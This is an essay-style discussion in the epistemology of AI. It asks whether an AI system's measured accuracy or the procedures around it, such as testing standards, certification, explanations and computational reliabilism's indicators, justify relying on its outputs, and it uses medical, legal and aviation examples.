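The problem is most severe for software that can kill many people at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, the system would fail on average once in about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

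Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at two shortcuts. One is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate drops. They applied this method to data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. A tester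 therefore has to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program. The same caution seems right for a hospital that puts each question to three language models and takes the majority answer, since models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

Butler and Finelli also show that the test becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run them quickly. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to about 16 months. This result is more encouraging for AI, because many AI systems answer only a few important questions a day. However, they add that someone must also check whether each output was correct, and for a difficult medical question that takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

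Littlewood and Strigini argue that the usual requirement for civil aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, is not unreasonably strict. It still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The certification guidelines for aircraft software set no numerical limit for software errors, because no method examined for estimating how likely errors were to remain in a program after checking was judged to deserve enough confidence. They instead give guidance on good development practice and documentation, in effect using procedures as a substitute for measurement.

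According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators' guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Anyone who needed a safer plant had to add separate safety mechanisms. A hospital could similarly use a simple program to block every dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the AI system recommended.

### Whether following a procedure shows any more

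One objection is that following a procedure doesn't establish the failure rate either. If it would take a billion hours of testing to show that a program is safe enough, a signed checklist cannot replace them. Littlewood and Strigini say that aviation certifies software by another, insufficient method because nobody can prove that the software meets the real requirement.

They also calculate how much confidence a development method's good record justifies. Suppose every program built by a method has turned out reliable enough, and an observer started with no view about the method. After *n* successes out of *n*, she should expect the next program to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 percent, and she would need 998 to reach 99.9 percent. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that someone knows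 the old programs really were reliable enough. For the most demanding requirements, only very long use could establish that they were.

Later authors have found little evidence linking development procedures to the reliability of the finished software. The National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still could not agree on what its recommended practices showed about a finished system.

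Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good practice is better understood as evidence that a program has no faults. Most recommended practices aim to prevent, find or rule out faults, so they can make a fault-free program more likely. They provide little evidence of whether a faulty program will fail once in 1,000 uses or once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that a program has no faults the probability of perfection.

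An invented example shows how evidence about the way a program was built could help. From the way a team built a small program, an assessor thinks it is 90 percent likely to be faultless and that, if it does have a fault, it will fail about once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it is faultless rises to about 96 percent, and her estimate of the chance that it will fail on its next use drops to about 1 in 25,000. The clean tests alone could not have justified so low an estimate. But the result depends heavily on the initial 90 percent, and she would need evidence about similar programs to defend that figure.

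This reasoning doesn't apply to System A, which got 30 queries wrong in its trial and so is not perfect. It could apply to the simple program that blocks excessive doses, because it is small enough to check completely. The hospital may therefore learn more from good development practice about the conventional software around a language model than about the model itself.

Littlewood and Strigini also complain that some people have used their 1993 argument to defend certification without numbers. They never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, and they note that faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests. As tests get longer, the main doubt becomes whether the program that checks the test results is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly complains that standards are unlikely to require measurement because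 engineers cannot measure reliability in every case. A team that merely follows the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk when it could have measured reliability.

The statistical argument matters more for some claims about an AI system than for others. A's trial is large enough to show that it gets between about 96 and 98 percent of such queries right, so a hospital that needs 95 percent has no statistical reason to ask for more evidence. But some of the wrong answers could be fatal, and the hospital might tolerate those only once in 100,000 queries. To show that A meets that standard, it would need about 300,000 test queries without a fatal mistake. If it can't run that many, it has good reason to look for other evidence, including evidence about how people built and checked the system. A reliabilist, who values procedures for their effect on accuracy, can agree with all of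 this.

### The moral "wrapper"

The moral argument would apply even to a system with an excellent and well-measured record. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think people who rely on machine learning are already reliabilists in practice. Developers often find the best design by trial and error and cannot explain why it works, but people use its outputs anyway because they are usually right. Smart and colleagues accept that this reliability can justify believing an output, and they think demands to explain a model's inner workings are probably misplaced when the only question is whether to believe its outputs.

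Smart and colleagues deny that reliability is enough for decisions that can change someone's life. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend and helps decide whether they go free. They note that it actually predicts whether the police will arrest them again. In law, medicine and banking, institutions that make life-changing decisions usually let people challenge them. Smart and colleagues say that a morally justified decision must be open to revision when new facts emerge, that the person affected must be able to contest it, and that a person must answer for it.

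A model's success rate provides none of these things. Smart and colleagues therefore propose a moral "wrapper", meaning human processes around a model's output that are carefully designed and tested to meet all three requirements. For instance, a parole board might show a prisoner his score, hear his response, and give one member the power to set the score aside and the duty to explain the decision. This example is only one interpretation, since Smart and colleagues don't describe a particular wrapper.

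They blame the difficulty partly on opacity, saying that a prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances because it is opaque and he cannot contest its inputs. This seems to confuse the model's opacity with the prisoner's inability to have new facts considered. A short published formula that used only his age and number of convictions would be transparent, but it would also leave out his recovery from addiction. An opaque model could still produce a new score after a clerk corrected a mistake in his record. The prisoner needs someone with the authority to take a new fact into account. The wrapper provides that person, and could do so without making the model easier to understand.

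### The right to an explanation

A prisoner who gets a hearing may still not know what to say at it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to know the rules behind important decisions about them. She says this right protects an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes corrected.

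Vredenburgh limits the argument to institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. She also follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that everyone can tolerate.

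One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that applicants without a lawyer in the family might have had the same evidence, but most would not have seen that it pointed to something wrong. To see that, they would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

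Vredenburgh thinks that decision-makers should state the general rule, the main reasons for it, and what people would usually have to do to get a different result. The explanation need not describe what happened inside the program. Her example is an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the fortnights, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned about 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she had no work and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had made the method public, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing how the program had handled their own file.

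She accepts that such explanations have drawbacks. A simple account of a very complex model may be inaccurate, and may leave people thinking they understand more than they do. She proposes giving people free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants, and making the duty to explain depend on the stakes. There is no right to an explanation for trivial decisions. When an institution imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that prevents them from learning how to comply with the rules.

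Critics doubt that this amounts to a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to get, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The welfare example gives their argument some support, because an auditor who compared a sample of the debts with people's payslips could have found the same mistake before anyone received a demand for money. However, an audit showing that the program is right 99 times in 100 doesn't help the hundredth person, who still has to get her own debt cancelled.

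Cordasco and Véliz argue that for some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, because people discover what matters as they go along. In these settings, they argue, giving explanations that are true and that outsiders can check makes decisions less accurate, so a general duty to give them would do harm. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to such explanations by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may still require full explanations in particular cases. Their objection seems strong for decisions such as whom to appoint to head a research laboratory. It is weaker for welfare payments, where the criteria are already written down and an official who can't state them has probably not applied them.

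### Whether the moral argument is about belief

The moral argument seems to concern what people do with an output, not whether they may believe it. Suppose a historian concludes from old risk scores that a prisoner released 30 years ago was probably arrested again. If the scores are reliable, her belief is reasonable. She doesn't have to give him a hearing first, because she won't do anything to him. But a judge who has watched a clear video of a robbery must still let the defendant answer the charge before she sends him to prison, even though she may have excellent reason to believe he did it.

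These writers' definitions fit this reading. Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on how decision-makers may *act*. In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), Buijsman says that his case for explanations concerns whether it is right to use a system, and that he makes no claim about whether belief in its outputs requires them. Smart and colleagues are harder to place, because they say that reliability cannot justify "moral knowledge", and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a prisoner's right to a hearing doesn't affect the belief that he will probably reoffend. It affects only the belief that the board may keep him in prison, which is a belief about how to act.

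Hearings can also affect what the board should believe, because they bring out information. If a prisoner shows that two of the convictions on his file belong to another man with the same name, the board has a defeater for his score and should stop both believing and using it. A reliabilist would welcome hearings for this reason, but would drop them if experience showed that they never made a score more accurate. Smart and colleagues would still keep them, because they think the prisoner has a claim to be heard.

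If the moral argument is about action, the institution can meet it without examining how the model works. For Buijsman, what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. A doctor could use an opaque system to alert her to a possible drug interaction, look up the two drugs herself, and then give the patient reasons that do not mention the system. Buijsman would avoid arrangements in which the system in effect decides and a person only checks its output. For the hospital, System A's missing record is therefore a reason not to withhold a drug from a patient on A's answer alone if nobody can then tell the patient why, but it is not a reason to disbelieve the answer.

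### Questions that only a fair procedure can settle

So far, we have assumed that there is a right answer for the system to get. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described situations where there isn't one. He classified procedures by whether there is a standard for a just result apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

In *perfect* procedural justice, there is a separate standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that always meets it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last piece. In *imperfect* procedural justice, there is a separate standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict all and only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In *pure* procedural justice, there is no separate standard. If people freely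 enter a fair bet and nobody cheats, any resulting division of the money is fair.

| Kind of procedure | Example of an AI task | What accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Share 84 night shifts equally among 12 nurses, with a program that rejects any rota that does not give each nurse seven | Defined, and 100 percent for every rota that gets through |
| Imperfect | Say whether two drugs are safe together | Defined, but below 100 percent |
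| Pure | Choose which 20 of 100 equally eligible patients receive a scarce drug | Undefined before the draw |

A proceduralist has little to add about the nurses' rota. Anyone can count the shifts, so it does not matter how a language model produced the rota, provided the final check works.

Most of the AI systems in the dispute are in the same category as the criminal trial. Buijsman suggests that those who defend accurate but opaque AI are implicitly appealing to imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, and an individual decision is justified if it comes from consistently applying that procedure. This helps explain how a hospital could defend one of A's wrong answers by saying that it used a good method in the normal way, much as a court would after an honest mistake. But the method is good only because of its results,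 so this is still an argument for accuracy.

Suppose, by contrast, that all 100 patients have an equal claim to the scarce drug and the hospital has promised to hold a lottery. Before the draw, there is no fact about which 20 ought to get the drug, so no system can be 97 percent accurate at picking them. If an official skipped the lottery and asked a language model for 20 names, he could not defend the list by saying that the model is accurate. Nor could he defend it by saying that a lottery could have produced the same names, because a fair procedure makes its result fair only if someone carries it out.

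In this case the pure procedural standard is correct. The hospital also needs a record of the draw, because nobody can tell from a list of 20 names whether the official drew them at random or picked his friends. Statistics are useful here only for testing the procedure. An inspector could run the lottery program thousands of times to check that each patient wins about 20 percent of the time, and could find, for example, that it favours names near the top of the list. After the draw there is a fact about who won, so a system that reports the winners can be right or wrong.

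Cases of this kind are probably less common than they look, because it is easy to confuse a question that has no right answer with one whose right answer nobody knows. Vardi and Sedoc's certificate was meant for recommendations that lack a known right answer, and hiring is a typical example. An employer can't check in advance which applicant would do the job best, but one of them might well do it better than the others, so accuracy is defined even though it is hard to measure. A system that usually picked poor workers would be a bad one even if the employer found this out only years later.

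Many decisions involve both kinds of question. To allocate donated kidneys, a hospital needs to know how long each patient would probably live with a new one, and a model can predict this more or less accurately. The hospital also needs to decide how much weight to give extra years of life compared with time already spent waiting. Some would say there is a correct weight that a wise person could find. Others would say that, within reasonable limits, the right weight is whatever a fair public decision process settles on. If the second view is right, a record of accurate predictions does not give a model the authority to choose the weight. Once the public has chosen it, however, the hospital can judge the model by how accurately it applies that weight.

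## Computational reliabilism, which treats procedures as evidence of reliability

A reliabilist who values procedures for their effect on accuracy still has to say which procedures matter, and how much. Computational reliabilism is the main attempt to do this. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which are programs that imitate something, such as an epidemic, by calculating what a mathematical model of it implies. Large simulations are epistemically opaque, meaning that no one can check every step. If justified belief required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing most of the results. Durán and Formanek therefore looked outside the computation for grounds to trust them.

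### The 2018 definition and its four sources

Their definition applies process reliabilism to one kind of process, simulation. Suppose a simulation, *m*, leads a scientist to believe a claim *p* about its results. If *m* is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time, her belief in *p* is justified. The claim can be specific (the Arctic will get warmer) or general (the results are accurate enough for their intended use).

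So far this adds little to Goldman. But unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require a scientist who claims that her simulation is reliable to have reasons for thinking so. If she points to a test that the simulation passed, she must also have reasons for trusting the test. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by placing people at random. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the result. But the reasons for trusting that program depend on other methods, which need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

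They name four sources of reliability. The most secure is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation means checking the results against the world. A program could solve its equations correctly and still fail validation because the equations misdescribed how people catch the disease. The pharmacy's trial of 1,000 queries was a kind of validation. Verification is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has written equations that give the right answer to a question about two drugs.

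Another source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and check whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented each person separately, while the other divided the population into areas and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, but in the second it affected 5 to 10 percent more of the population, which the researchers attributed to the assumption of even mixing. Durán and Formanek think the agreement gives scientists good reason to believe the timing. It gives them some reason, but both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement can't show that those conditions were right. Butler and Finelli similarly worried about separate teams of programmers making the same mistakes.

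The remaining sources of reliability are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and expert knowledge. The history lets engineers reuse techniques that worked before. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. However, climate science has too little data for much validation, so it must rely more on expertise. Durán and Formanek do not say how to measure how much reliability each source contributes.

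### Three types of indicator

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning. He replaces the four sources with a longer and looser collection of reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types. These indicators are methods, metrics or practices that count as evidence that a system is reliable. His main example of a good system is BenevolentAI, which searches biomedical data and research papers. Richardson and colleagues used it in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19.

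| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well people build, test and maintain the system | Comparing a program's forecasts of a disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it |
| Scientific practice | How well the system draws on expertise and accepted theory | BenevolentAI's map of known links between diseases, genes and drugs |
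| Social acceptance | How researchers and others debate, accept or reject its outputs | The dispute over whether baricitinib was safe for patients with weak immune systems |

In that dispute, critics pointed out that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses. Richardson's team largely agreed and accepted limits on when to rely on the system. Durán concludes that good engineering and good science were not enough, since neither had exposed the danger. A reliabilist can agree, because the debate helped people find out when the system's suggestion was wrong.

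Indicators can also count against a system. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism in case the software failed. Someone who had checked any of these beforehand would have had a reason to distrust the machine.

### The face classifier

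Durán's main example of a bad system is a network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals. By his account, Wu and Zhang trained it in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network used features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance level. They concluded that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. They also announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

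Durán misreads the AUC (area under the curve) as meaning that the network classified about 95 percent of the faces correctly. The AUC measures how well a system ranks cases. The network gives every photograph a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a criminal has a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph of a non-criminal. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sorting the photographs into two groups also requires a cut-off, and the share of correct answers depends on which cut-off someone chooses.

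Suppose three criminals score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-criminals score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The criminal scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one criminal and one non-criminal, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.6, the system gets five of the six people right. With a cut-off of 0.95, it labels everybody a non-criminal and gets only three right, although the AUC is the same. If the scores in each of Wu and Zhang's groups followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.954 would mean at most about 89 percent correct answers on their collection. The 95 percent figure, which Durán and Pozzi also give, is therefore probably too high.

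In a crowd with a much smaller share of criminals than the collection's 40 percent, most of the network's alarms would be false even at 95 percent accuracy, as with the screening model for a rare disease. If 1 in 100 passers-by had a conviction and the network was wrong about 5 percent of each group, only 16 percent of the people it flagged would have one. The test with random labels suggests that something in the photographs was correlated with the real labels, but that could have been a difference between the two sets of pictures unrelated to crime, like the space above the shoulders in the Covid X-rays. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing, but they could not be sure they had thought of every such difference.

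### Why accuracy and transparency are not enough

A pure reliabilist could therefore reject the network because nobody had shown that it would be accurate in use. Durán goes further and holds that even high accuracy would not justify believing its outputs. He points out that developers can get a high score by choosing convenient data and settings, but a reliabilist would also object to trusting such a score. He also mentions Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they move. But someone who used Ptolemy's tables to find Mars was surely justified in expecting to see it there, even though it was a mistake to believe the theory. Similarly, a good score might support a belief about which group a photograph belonged to, but not a law about the faces of honest people.

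Durán's best point is that who counts as a "criminal" depends on the law and on social conditions, and Wu and Zhang built the network without drawing on research about either. This research would have given them reason to doubt that a pattern in one set of faces would hold anywhere else. A reliabilist would therefore want to use it as evidence of how accurate the network is likely to be.

Durán rejects transparency too. Its defenders hold that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the system reached it and she has reason to think that this account is correct. Durán replies, correctly, that knowing which facial features the network used would not make it reasonable to call anyone a criminal. He adds that justifying an output by appealing to the functions that computed it is circular, and he treats the AUC as an appeal of this kind. Treating the AUC this way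 seems wrong, because it compares the network's scores with labels that the network did not produce, so it is an outside check much like the validation he recommends.

Durán also understates the value of transparency. An explanation may fail to justify an output and still be a defeater for it. For example, a judge who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have an excellent reason to ignore its output. Durán concedes in a note that a defender of explanations could say something similar.

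### A system that may be reliable in only one place

Durán thinks the choices experts build into a system may suit only one setting. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients. He describes it as accurate in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

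The case is less clear than Durán suggests. IBM's system could have been right when it disagreed with local doctors. It also may not have been very reliable in the United States, since Durán cites reports that IBM's claims for it were exaggerated. Still, a Danish hospital would have been unwise to assume that an American track record would hold in Denmark.

### Whether indicators make a system reliable or only show that it is

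This view may no longer be a form of reliabilism. In Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. He adds that, to achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system in accordance with a range of indicators. This could be a practical remark about how people usually get accurate systems, or it could be an extra condition, which would make computational reliabilism a procedural standard despite its name.

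Durán's texts support both readings. In an earlier draft, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), he attributed a "reliability-conferring property" to indicators. In the published chapter he says only that they either have this property or serve as means of conferring reliability, and he declines to commit further. Yet he concludes the chapter by saying that being reliable *means* that people made and used the system with suitable indicators. He also calls good technical performance and scientific grounding necessary but not sufficient for justification. In 2026, however, he and two co-authors described one indicator as "evidential rather than constitutive".

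His microscope example suggests an answer. The makers use the laws of optics to design the lenses, which makes the images sharper. Trained observers can tell a cell from a speck of dust, which prevents mistakes. These practices *cause* the observations to be reliable. A successful test on objects of known size is good evidence that the images are reliable, though it doesn't improve them. Reliability doesn't *consist* in the practices or the test, because if someone who knew no optics ground a perfect lens by luck, the image would be just as sharp. A reliabilist can therefore say that indicators confer reliability, as long as "confer" means "help to cause".

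Social acceptance is the hardest type to fit in. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for different patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. He says that the finding was statistically accurate, but that physicians regard the system as unreliable because they expect its predictions to assume the same care for everyone, when patients with asthma receive different care. He infers that technical and scientific indicators are not enough for reliability. But the network may have been reliable for predicting what would happen to patients with asthma under their usual care, and unreliable for predicting what would happen if a hospital treated them like everyone else. The physicians' objection revealed this difference, but the system would have been just as dangerous as a guide to treatment if they had all accepted it.

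### When the indicators are good and the outputs are poor

Suppose a diagnostic program has a published validation study, expert designers and the approval of the medical profession, but is wrong in 40 percent of cases because of an undiscovered fault. The definition implies that doctors who believe its outputs are not justified, since the program is not reliable. This seems harsh, because they did everything anyone could ask of them, but it would be fair to call them blameless, since they had good reasons to think the program reliable. If indicators made a system reliable, we would have to say that the program was reliable all along, which is absurd.

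Humphreys raises a related problem, arguing that one terrible mistake can be reason enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition program might nearly always identify the right suspect but once pick out an innocent person. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers that such errors occur when some indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his cases is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its software tried to store a number too large for the space available. Engineers had reused code that worked on Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket.

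This is a good diagnosis of the Ariane failure, but it was much easier to make afterwards. If every serious error shows that an indicator was defective, then sound indicators can never mislead, and nobody can be sure their indicators are sound until the system has failed or been retired. It would be better to admit that good indicators sometimes accompany bad systems, just as a good medical test sometimes gives the wrong result.

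### When the indicators are poor and the outputs are good

By contrast, the nurse who found an unlabelled program on an old computer had no indicators of its reliability, although it was right 99 percent of the time. If accuracy alone is enough for justification, her belief was justified, and BonJour's objection about the clairvoyant applies again. Durán and Formanek could reply that she had no right to claim that the program was reliable. This reply is an improvement, but she still seems to have been wrong to believe the program's answer.

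Durán considers a less extreme case, an imaginary version of BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data without using any accepted theory. He thinks that before believing its suggestion of a drug, researchers should fit it into what they know about the disease and wait for clinical trials. But much of the justification would then come from the trials. If the system kept suggesting drugs that later succeeded in trials, its record would eventually be a good reason to take the next suggestion seriously.

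The same goes for System A, which does well on technical performance but has little support from the other two types of indicator. If all three types are necessary, the hospital must reject A's answers whatever its score, as a pure proceduralist would. If indicators are evidence of reliability, the trial alone may be enough to accept A's answers to queries like those in the trial. The other indicators then matter mainly where the trial provides little evidence, such as with new kinds of patients, after an update, or for errors too rare for the trial to measure. Treating indicators as evidence is the more plausible version of the view, but it makes the value of each procedure an empirical question, and the history of software safety standards suggests that the answer is often unknown.

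### Weighing indicators that conflict

Durán acknowledges that he has no full account of how to rank or weigh indicators when they conflict. He thinks their importance depends on the context, people's aims and values, and the habits of the community that builds and uses the system.

A hospital may have to weigh indicators that conflict. Suppose A passes its trial, but an experienced pharmacist complains that it seems to ignore kidney disease. If indicators are evidence, the hospital can in principle weigh each one by how much more often it turns up with reliable systems than with unreliable ones. Say the hospital initially thought A was as likely to be reliable as not, a reliable system is ten times as likely as an unreliable one to pass such a trial, and an unreliable system is four times as likely as a reliable one to attract such a complaint. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,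 the odds that A is reliable are now 10 to 4, or about 71 percent.

The numbers are invented, and for most indicators nobody has real ones. To get them, researchers would have to follow many systems and record which indicators each one had and how often it was right. Here the hospital would do better to test A on 200 patients with kidney disease. The pharmacist's complaint may be more useful as a suggestion about what to test than as a reason to lower A's overall rating.

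### The person who reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilists have assessed the wrong process. Beliefs belong to people, so the process that has to be reliable includes the person who reads the output. If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the software's limits will look again. The same output can therefore lead to a reliably formed belief in one person and an unreliably formed belief in another.

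Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot, from the KIARA research project, that could help a police officer search a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot maps radiation, but the current version detects only radiation from solid objects, so it might miss a contaminated liquid or gas. Gamma rays may also hide alpha or beta rays. An officer who doesn't know about these limits could wrongly conclude from an accurate reading that a room is safe.

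*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* offers an indicator for such combinations. A person and a system achieve complementarity if they make fewer or less costly errors together than either would alone:

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)},

where *L* is the total error on a set of cases with known answers. If a pharmacist alone makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 queries and A alone makes 30, they achieve complementarity if they make 20 together, but not if they make 40.

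The paper treats past complementarity as strong evidence that the combination is reliable, though neither necessary nor sufficient. If either the person or the system never made a mistake, no team could do better. A team that makes 400 mistakes would beat a person who makes 500 and a system that makes 450, but nobody should rely on it. Even when the team does better overall, results can be worse for some groups of patients, or the improvement can take more staff time than it is worth.

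A simpler reason not to make too much of this indicator is that testing for complementarity requires measuring the team's own error rate, which is more direct evidence of the team's reliability than the comparison is. The comparison adds a reason to keep both the pharmacist and the system.

### Stakes, certificates and attackers

Schmidt and Blatt also complain that Durán and Formanek never say how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They think this depends on the moral stakes, and support this with a well-known example. Someone remembers that her bank is open on Saturdays. If the worst that can happen is a small fine for a late deposit, she seems to know that it will be open this Saturday. If a late deposit would be disastrous, she seems not to know until she checks. A false belief about radiation could kill people, so the robot and its operator would have to be right very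 often.

Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge in this way. One could say instead that the customer knows the same thing in both cases but has more reason to double-check in the second, like the pharmacist who calls the prescriber.

Most people who use or are affected by a system can't assess its indicators. A patient can't judge a validation study, and a police officer can't examine the work of hundreds of programmers. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that these people usually have to rely on certifiers, expert institutions that check both the system and the training of its users. A certificate gives ordinary users a reason they can state for trusting the system, but it is also another indicator, and someone needs grounds for trusting it. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies usually have such grounds, because others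 are free to expose a certifier's misconduct. Figures on how often certified systems later failed would be a better reason to trust a certificate.

Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt follow Alvarado, who argued in 2024 that evidence from outside a system cannot completely replace knowledge of how it works, because people need some idea of where errors might come from and what they would be like. For example, a certifier who did not know that the radiation map was designed for solid objects might test it only on solid objects, and it would pass.

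Schmidt and Blatt also report a warning from Pawlowski and Barman (2025) that the four sources of reliability are open to doubt when someone may be trying to make the system fail. A track record from ordinary use shows how a system handles the cases that come up. An attacker looks for the cases it gets wrong and can reuse them, so a system that fails once in 10,000 ordinary queries might fail every time the attacker uses it. Pawlowski and Barman propose a broader robustness analysis that accounts for attacks and continues for as long as the system is in use.

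## Whether a language model has a stable ability that could be reliable

A track record helps predict the next answer only if whatever produced the record also produces that answer. We usually take this for granted with people. A pharmacist who knew her doses last week has the same training and memory this week. It is less clear what carries over from one of a language model's answers to the next. Some reliabilists think a source without a lasting ability doesn't deserve belief, even if it is usually right.

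### Why some reliabilists require a faculty

Greco (2010), in *The problem of strange and fleeting processes*, discusses a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in which a person has a rare brain lesion that, among other effects, makes her believe she has a brain lesion. The process that produces this belief is perfectly reliable, but it seems wrong to say that she knows she has a lesion. Greco thinks the same about any process that is strange or fleeting enough.

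Beddor explains that Greco responds by requiring a belief to come from stable and reliable dispositions that make up the thinker's cognitive character. A faculty is a lasting ability of this kind, such as sight or memory, that works in much the same way from case to case. Greco also requires the disposition to be well integrated with the thinker's others. It should produce more than a few isolated beliefs and respond to evidence against them. The lesion produces only one belief and is unconnected to how the patient learns anything else. Beddor points out that the clairvoyant Norman could pass part of this test, since he might have daily hunches that all fit with what he sees and hears.

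*No Work for Epistemic Dispositions* quotes Ernest Sosa's early definition of an intellectual virtue as a disposition to believe correctly, relative to an environment. Sosa later explained competence with the example of an archer. If one gust blows her arrow off course and another blows it back, she hits the target, but not because of her skill. He also divided a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. A good driver who is asleep still has her underlying skill (the seat), but she is in no shape to drive. If she is awake but on an icy road, she is in the wrong situation.

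A user of AI may not need to insist that the model has a faculty. Norman could reasonably believe his hunches once he had checked enough of them, however strange their source, and a user could reasonably believe a strange program's outputs on the same basis. There is more reason to require stability, because a record of past hunches would not help if the power behind them could suddenly disappear.

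### What could play that part in a language model

One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns one text into another. They are stable enough, since they stay the same from answer to answer until the company replaces them, but they are too general to count as a faculty. The same weights can produce a correct dose, a limerick, or a wrong dose that a user requested for a quiz. In Sosa's terms, the weights are at most the seat of an ability, the instructions and settings are something like its shape, and the questions and available records are its situation. A hospital that tests a model with one set of instructions and uses it with another has therefore changed the shape, even though the weights are the same.

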